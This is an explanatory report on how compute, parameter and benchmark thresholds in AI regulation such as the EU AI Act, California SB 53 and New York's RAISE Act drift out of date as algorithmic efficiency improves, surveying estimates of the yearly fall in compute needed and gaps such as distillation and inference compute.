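# How measures of AI capability used in governance go out of date

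## What are capability proxies, and how does one go out of date?

Governments that regulate advanced AI want to examine the few models that could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and leave the others alone. But regulators have to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do, and sometimes before they have been trained. Even after a model is trained, it takes time to learn what it can do. The European Union acknowledges in the preamble to its main AI law, the AI Act (Recital 111), that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

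Dangerous capability, the ability of an AI system to cause severe harm or materially help someone cause it, is hard to measure, so laws rely on proxies, which are easily measured quantities that stand in for it. A threshold is the value of the proxy at which a duty, a review or a prohibition begins. The threshold stays the same after the law passes, but its relation to dangerous capability can change, and this change is called metric drift. A threshold is stale when drift has gone so far that it no longer separates the models its drafters had in mind from the rest.

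### The quantities that regulators measure

Training compute is the most important proxy in law. A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer runs it over an enormous body of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications.

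For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all the tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens in its main run, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula covers only the main run and ignores some smaller computations, such as comparing distant tokens in long texts.

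A developer knows N and D before starting, so it can tell in advance whether a planned model will cross a line. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, lists this as one of six advantages of using compute as a measure. The others are that compute roughly tracks performance, that nobody can train a model without it, that it is an objective number, that outsiders can verify it afterwards, and that large amounts cost so much that a high threshold spares universities and small firms. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, includes similar preferences. Under the text in the legal archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), officials who review the law's definitions must consider how early a developer can know whether it falls under them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can check it. These criteria concern ease of administration,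 and a measure could meet all of them without indicating how dangerous a model is.

The link between compute and danger rests on an observed pattern called a scaling law. As developers add compute, data and parameters together, a model's error in predicting unseen text falls along a smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show steady progress. They may be right, but the jumps still matter to regulators because many of the harms at issue are also all-or-nothing. An intruder, for example, either gets into a network or does not. Compute was therefore an imprecise proxy from the start. An imprecise proxy can still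 serve for decades if its margin of error stays steady, but not if it drifts, meaning that the error keeps growing in the same direction.

Parameter count is even simpler, because the developer fixes it at the design stage and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) can count them. It is the first criterion listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a reprint of the part of the AI Act that guides the Commission when it classifies a model individually. But it leaves out the amount of training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, from 2024, had 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula above, the Llama model used more than twice as much compute as GPT-3, with about a twentieth of the parameters.

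Chip throughput measures the hardware instead of the model. It is a rate, in operations per second, whereas training compute is a total, which the law-review article compares to the distance a car has travelled. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second will reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. US export controls use a version called total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score just by quoting a different format. An accelerator that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. Officials can read the inputs off a data sheet, and a customs service can stop a chip because, unlike a trained model, it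 is a physical object.

Benchmark scores are the proxy closest to capability itself. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. It is far cheaper than a real-world trial, and it lets a regulator compare models from different companies. But no one can test a model until it has been trained, and a test of general knowledge is only an indirect measure of the ability to do harm.

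### The compute thresholds in law

The EU has the lowest of the main thresholds. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as posing systemic risk. *GPAI models*, a reprint of the surrounding articles, lists the resulting duties. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. New York's RAISE Act copies the Californian definition almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) shows, and the Senate's *S. 8828* contains the duties. South Korea also chose 10^26 but added two conditions, which the law firm Shin & Kim sets out in *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first such threshold anywhere. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that threshold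 as 10^26 and the order as revoked. Section 4.2(b) of the order also set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

| Instrument | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to test the model, including adversarially, to assess and mitigate risks, and to report serious incidents | In force |
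| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Public transparency report and incident reports; developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Similar duties, with most incident reports due within 72 hours; developers above the same revenue line must also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
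| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus cutting-edge technology, plus a likely broad and significant impact on fundamental rights | Risk assessment and mitigation over the system's life, a risk-management system, and submission of the results to the science ministry | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

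The same power of ten can mean different things in two of these rows. When *The Role of Compute Thresholds* appeared, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and the usual estimates covered only the final training run on text prediction. The European total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California and New York count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, but their definitions do not mention synthetic data. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate training text could therefore report a higher figure under the European rules than under California's for the same model.

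### Four ways a proxy drifts

Better algorithms, data and model designs reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed FLOP threshold eventually excludes models as capable as those it once covered. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements alone are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 after three years, or four doublings, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds.

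Capability can also come from inputs that the rule does not count. A finished model that reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can solve problems it would otherwise fail, with no change in its training compute. Ansari surveyed the European and American thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to this inference compute, the operations a model uses when it runs. Ansari suggests, as an illustration and not a measurement, that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP in a single pass might need only 10^24 with repeated sampling and longer reasoning. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, opens a similar gap, because the small model's total does not include the strong model's training. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from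 frontier models at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The replacement text, which the governor signed three months later, dropped that clause.

Companies may also change their behavior in response to a threshold. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP has a reason to stop at 9 × 10^25 if that spares it a set of legal duties, and it may lose little by doing so. Ansari reports four ways to limit the loss, identified by the governance researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model that someone has already trained, and spending more on inference. The incentive to stay under a threshold depends on the consequences of crossing it, so a ban on sales gives a company a much stronger reason to redesign a chip than a duty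 to publish a report gives it to redesign a training run. Economists call this effect Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed of British monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law explains only part of metric drift, because algorithms would improve even if governments had never set thresholds.

A test can also go out of date through what researchers call saturation, when models keep improving but their scores no longer show it because the test has a highest possible score. Compute has no such maximum, so it does not saturate. GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU in March 2023, and by the middle of 2024 models from several companies scored within a point of one another, just under 90%. If a regulator had written "above 85% on MMLU" into a rule, almost every leading model would have passed the threshold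 by then, and it could not have been used to rank them.

### Missed models and false alarms

An outdated threshold can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one, and the two errors call for opposite corrections. Which error occurs as the threshold ages depends on what the law is trying to catch. The EU's target moves with the frontier, because high-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At fourfold growth, a frontier model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have a sixteenth of the frontier's compute two years later. Under the EU's definition, a fixed threshold therefore catches more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, and the remedy is to raise it.

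A compute threshold tied to a fixed level of harm ought to fall as training becomes more efficient, because a model can then become that dangerous with less compute. California defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm from a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 reflects concern with both the frontier and this fixed level of harm, but a single threshold cannot rise to track one and fall to track the other. The law's annual review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model fitted to models at the frontier, yet the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

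How much each error matters depends on what the threshold is used for. All the instruments in the table mainly use thresholds to trigger scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends this use, as a filter that leads to closer examination. A threshold used this way should err on the low side, because closer examination can clear a harmless model after some testing and paperwork, but it cannot find a dangerous model that the filter let through.

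The AI Act comes nearest to that design. The provider of a model above 10^25 can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. South Korea's extra conditions correct only one of the errors. Because all three must hold, they can exempt a model above 10^26 but can never bring in a model below it. California has no procedure for designating individual models and only encourages developers to report critical incidents involving models below its threshold.

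When crossing a threshold triggers an outright ban, there is no later stage at which to correct mistakes. If an export rule bars chips above a certain throughput, the manufacturer loses harmless sales above the limit, and a dangerous sale below it is hard to reverse once the hardware is abroad. New York's law imposes a conditional ban. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but it can lift the ban by filing the statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Crossing 10^25 FLOP does not trigger that restriction by itself, so a model that the threshold covers by mistake can stay on sale while its provider contests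 the classification.

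## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

If a law sets a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the capability achievable with that much compute will still change. How long the threshold stays useful depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to about sixtyfold.

The simplest description assumes that the requirement shrinks by the same factor every year:

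C(t) = C0 · g^(−t)

The efficiency factor g is the factor by which the training compute needed for a capability falls in one year. A capability that needs C0 at the start therefore needs C(t) = C0 / g^t after t years. With g = 3, a capability that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP takes 3 × 10^25 a year later and 10^25 the year after. The halving time is the t at which C(t) is half of C0. At that point g^t = 2, and taking logarithms gives t = ln 2 / ln g. Similarly, the requirement falls by a factor of ten in ln 10 / ln g years.

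Executive Order 14110, for example, set its 10^26 threshold at the end of October 2023, about 3.1 years before December 2026.

| g | Halving time | Time to lose a factor of ten | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 4 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year | 8 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 2 months | 0.6 years | 3 × 10^20 |

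If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), a capability that required 10^26 FLOP in 2023 came to require less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP around December 2025. If the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year (g = 6), this happened ten months earlier.

The last row's figure of 3 × 10^20 FLOP is absurdly low. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would perform that many in nine days, and GPT-3 took a thousand times as much compute in 2020. Nobody has trained anything stronger than the original GPT-4 with so little compute. The sixtyfold estimate has some value, but it describes models from 2023 to 2025, and some of the trend lines behind it span only a few months. Developers can often cut the compute needed for a new capability very quickly at first, but progress slows once they have made the easiest improvements.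 The formula applies the same rate indefinitely, so at g = 60 it reduces a requirement of 10^26 FLOP to a single operation in under fifteen years.

Errors in g also compound. With g at 3 or at 60, estimates of the compute needed differ by a factor of 20 after one year and by more than 10,000 after 3.1 years. A measured g can therefore support a claim about next year, and perhaps the year after, but not a schedule for the next decade.

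### How researchers estimate g

Companies rarely disclose training compute, and most benchmarks saturate too quickly to be tracked for long. Researchers therefore have to infer how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and the result depends heavily on their method.

The familiar figure of threefold a year goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law:

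L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is a model's average error in predicting the next token, and N and D are again its parameters and training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants to fit. The researchers then let parameters and data count for more in later models, so that one parameter in a 2020 model is equivalent to several in a 2015 model. They tried about 90 versions of this equation on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's error on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. In their preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so g is about 2.7, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study.

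The estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023, and it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods on any given date. Anson Ho, one of its authors, has since called that assumption clearly false. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill of MIT that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

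Newer work follows capability instead of prediction error. That requires a scale long enough to hold both old and new models, which no single benchmark provides. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by joining many benchmarks together with a single equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The letters have new meanings here. C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fitted capabilities are 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the equation predicts scores of about 83% and 93%. At difficulty 3 and the same slope, it predicts about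 20% and 41%, so the harder test separates the two models better.

Only the scores can be observed, so a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. The data here are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale, because other models took both tests. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the researchers set them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

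Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It uses each model's best result on a benchmark, corrects for lucky guesses and known errors in the questions, and leaves out models with fewer than four results. GPT-5 scores about 150, and GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A single score cannot show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images.

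Ho and colleagues calculated g from capability using a second equation, C = k · ln F + b, where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The constant k is the capability gained by multiplying compute by e, about 2.7. It averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each made up of models that share a recipe but differ in size. Among frontier models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. If capability is held constant, ln F can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year, which is g.

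That last step is sensitive to small changes in k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The three Llama families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which correspond to values of g from 20 down to 4. With statistical error included, Ho and colleagues put the range of g at 1 to 50. The estimates of k come from twelve models, and nobody knows why the newest family differs so much from the other two.

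*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates the rate of decline without using k. Scher took the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and identified the models that reached each score level with less training compute than any earlier model. For each level, Scher fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time to get a rate of decline. The rates ranged from 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement of each level was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

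As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and surpassed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a roughly fortyfold reduction per year. Scher's overall estimate is more moderate than the title, with the compute needed falling by a factor of 20 over the coming year and an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

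Ho's best guess after reviewing this evidence is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Unlike the older estimates, this one is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. In one of the simpler comparisons in Epoch AI's review, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, which implies a two- to fivefold fall a year.

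### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from treating frontier progress and catch-up as the same thing. Frontier progress is the extra capability a leading developer gets from a given amount of compute because its methods have improved. Catch-up is the fall in the compute anyone needs to match an existing capability.

Developers who are catching up have several advantages over the leader. They know that the goal is reachable, and often they know roughly how the leader got there. They can also distil a stronger model, whose training compute isn't counted as part of theirs. And the first model to reach a level may have used more compute than necessary. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the score levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, although, as Scher points out, the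 field didn't make a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week.

A commenter on the article suspected that the whole result came from models that used compute inefficiently, naming Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher recalculated without those two, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method unreliable, because estimates as far apart as 2 and 30,000 show that it is sensitive to details. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers trained them for the tests, or because they use more inference compute, which the training totals omit.

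Scher and the critic then made forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold decline. The critic predicted about 3 × 10^23, a thirteenfold decline. Although they disagreed about method, their forecasts were less than a factor of two apart, and both implied declines far greater than threefold.

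The contrast also appears within a single dataset. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to growth in compute, which rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the sample period. It attributes a factor of only 7.5 to algorithmic improvements that all developers shared. Over the same period, the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Techniques that individual developers kept to themselves explain part of the difference. The paper estimates that the compute needed for the same capability varied between developers by a factor of up to 61.

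Price data suggest a rate near the lower end of the range. The price of running a model at a fixed level of capability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level, but cheaper hardware and changes in pricing account for some of that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models, with hardware gains removed. Training could improve at a different rate from running models, but this estimate is still a reason to doubt the highest ones.

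| Estimate | What it follows | Central g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a fixed prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a fixed capability, using models at the capability frontier | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The same, using the models with the most efficient methods of their time | 9 | 3–40 |
| Scher | Least compute yet used to reach a fixed index score, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | 2–200 around an overall view of 20 |
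| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement for all training compute | 10 | 2–50 |

For a threshold tied to a fixed level of harm, the rate of catch-up matters most, because the danger depends on how little compute anyone needs to reproduce the capability. Assuming that this compute falls by a factor of three in a year is then too low for planning, and a factor of 10 to 20 is a better central assumption for the year ahead. A threshold meant to track the frontier depends more on how fast the leading developers' own compute grows.

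The most demanding case is a ban on training above a certain amount of compute. Barnett (2026) considers this in *The Closing Window* and cites the range of 3 to 60. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett argues that control through compute would probably no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

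### Why g depends on the scale of training

The formula C(t) = C0 · g^(−t) implicitly assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues assumed it in 2025 because they lacked the data to test it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this assumption as a weakness of current estimates and calls for measurements at several scales.

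Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used a quantity called the compute-equivalent gain in their experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If a new method reaches some level of performance with 10^20 FLOP and the old method needs 5 × 10^20, the gain is 5. A method is scale-dependent if this gain changes with the amount of compute.

They first took a small modern language model and swapped its components one at a time for older ones. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, they came to a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer appeared in 2017, but the measured saving was a factor of 7.9.

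Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's compute advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one, and they extrapolate it to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, around 10^22 FLOP on their trend line, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers, a further 3.7-fold from a better rule, known as Chinchilla, for dividing compute between parameters and data, and 2.6-fold from smaller improvements. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,400-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. At very small scales, the same eleven years of research reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100.

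These results are extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale that the researchers' conclusion applies to. The researchers did not run their own experiments on training data, and their account covers developments only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

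Data may matter more than architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. That is well below the estimates from frontier models. One would expect this difference if the largest gains appear only at large scale, but these small runs also exclude everything developers do after pretraining.

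Scale dependence makes a single g misleading. The compute needed for a capability can fall quickly near the frontier, where training runs are large, but the decline slows as the requirement reaches smaller scales, where the new methods help less. A g measured at 10^25 FLOP will then exaggerate how soon the same capability comes within reach of a small laboratory or a desktop computer. Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may also come from growth in compute, so g could fall if training runs stopped growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this link by treating algorithmic progress as a spillover from investment in compute.

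The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that adopts a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, and trains a larger model every year. Its efficiency gain grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. Someone could therefore report rapid progress against an old baseline even though current developers have gained nothing on each other or on last year's methods.

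Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how the measured gain from better algorithms depends on the measuring procedure. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It could estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the gain is a factor of 3.3. It could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match that model. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is a factor of 2.5. Davidson guesses that companies use the first procedure, which attributes some of the benefit of scaling up to algorithms. Davidson thinks the exaggeration is small because companies probably compare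 models every few months. It could be much larger in a study that compares 2023 methods with a 2012 baseline.

Davidson wants to know whether AI could improve itself rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. A regulator with a fixed threshold instead needs to know how little compute the 2026 methods need to match the *2025* model. By Davidson's numbers, if the gain keeps shrinking at the same rate below 10^25 FLOP, the new methods need about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a gain of 2.1. So one year of progress at one company can give a g of 3.3, 2.5 or 2.1, and the lowest is the right one for the decay formula.

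Governments might try to slow g by limiting the compute available for research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute that researchers reported using to develop each one. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of the 36.

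Barnett concludes that neither such caps alone nor export controls on chips alone are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the totals include only published experiments, so they omit failed attempts and most later tests at full scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, those tests matter a great deal, because a researcher limited to small runs might discard an idea that helps only in large ones. The compute used for new innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might have some effect.

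### Is AI-assisted research raising g?

AI systems now help with the research that makes AI more efficient. If they speed up that research, g will rise and estimates of it from past data will be too low.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence on three of four measures that capabilities have accelerated, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The acceleration began in 2024, when reasoning training arrived, and the gains were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This pattern fits a new training technique better than it fits AI speeding up research in general.

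A rise in g would also be hard to see in capability scores. In the 2025 model of Ho and colleagues, yearly growth in capability is k times the logarithm of the growth in compute, plus the yearly rise in b. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, compute contributes 0.25 and the rise in b contributes 0.30. The total, 0.55, matches the growth they observed at the frontier. If g doubled from 6 to 12, the contribution from b would rise to 0.42 and the total to 0.67. This is the upper end of their 95% confidence interval for the existing trend, so a doubling of g could be mistaken for noise. In their simulations, an automatic test for acceleration detected a twofold change in the growth of *capability* within two or three months, but also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs where nothing had changed.

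The companies' own estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. OpenAI has called fortyfold a year a reasonable estimate for the fall in the cost of a given level of intelligence, which also reflects cheaper hardware and lower prices. The two figures are compatible, and neither shows whether the pace is changing.

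Their disclosures in late 2026 are more informative. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. McCandlish's statement suggests a high g. The loss curves only show how loss changed over time, so a faster fall could come from better methods, more compute or both.

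Outsiders face the same difficulty with individual models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several explanations for a jump in Anthropic's results that came with its Mythos model. The company may have been catching up after a weak period, or it may have used much more compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. AI may also have made Anthropic's researchers several times as productive, though Todd doubts this. McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the training compute of "most" Claude models, which somewhat weakens the compute explanation, but Mythos may be an exception.

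There is direct evidence that AI is changing how researchers work. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. The evaluation group METR reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But more code does not necessarily make training more efficient, especially if researchers must wait for large experiments to learn which ideas work.

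g is probably higher than it was before 2024, mainly because of reasoning training and better data. It is still unclear whether AI-assisted research has raised it further. The companies could find out by training models with this year's methods at last year's scale, and Davidson has asked them to publish the results.

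## What do compute and parameter counts leave out?

Every estimate of g compares a model's capability with its training compute, so it depends on which compute is counted. Legal compute thresholds depend on this too. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, so counting pretraining alone captured almost all of it. Developers have since found other sources of capability, including training on the outputs of stronger models, reinforcement learning, and compute used after training ends.

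When capability comes from inputs that compute and parameter counts leave out, two models with the same count can differ widely in capability, and no threshold on that count can separate them. Algorithmic progress is a different problem, because if better algorithms were the only change, legislators could keep a threshold current by lowering it from time to time.

### Learning from a stronger model

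In ordinary pretraining, a model that reads "The surgeon washed her" learns only that the next word was "hands". In distillation, a stronger model called the teacher supplies its own probability for every possible next word, perhaps 85% for "hands", 4% for "hair" and 2% for "face". The student then adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ p_T(v) · ln p_S(v)

The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary, where p_T is the teacher's probability for that word and p_S is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Each position in the text now carries information about all the plausible continuations, so the student can learn more from the same amount of text.

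A company can read these probabilities from its own model or from an open-weight one. Rivals who can reach a model only through its paid interface usually get only the finished text. They collect these answers, preferably with the reasoning steps, and train their own models on them as they would on any other text.

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student. In a hypothetical case with two dense models, a teacher with 500 billion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens and then generates 2 trillion tokens. A student with 20 billion parameters is trained on those 2 trillion tokens. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token and training it takes about 6N, as in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025).

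| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 6 × 10^25 |
| Producing the teacher's outputs | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 2 × 10^24 |
| Training the student | 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) | 2.4 × 10^23 |

The student's own training accounts for 0.4% of the total compute. A rule that counts only this training puts the model at one-fortieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although its abilities derive from a training run that used six times the threshold. The EU also counts the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs if they are not public, which raises the student's total to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the threshold.

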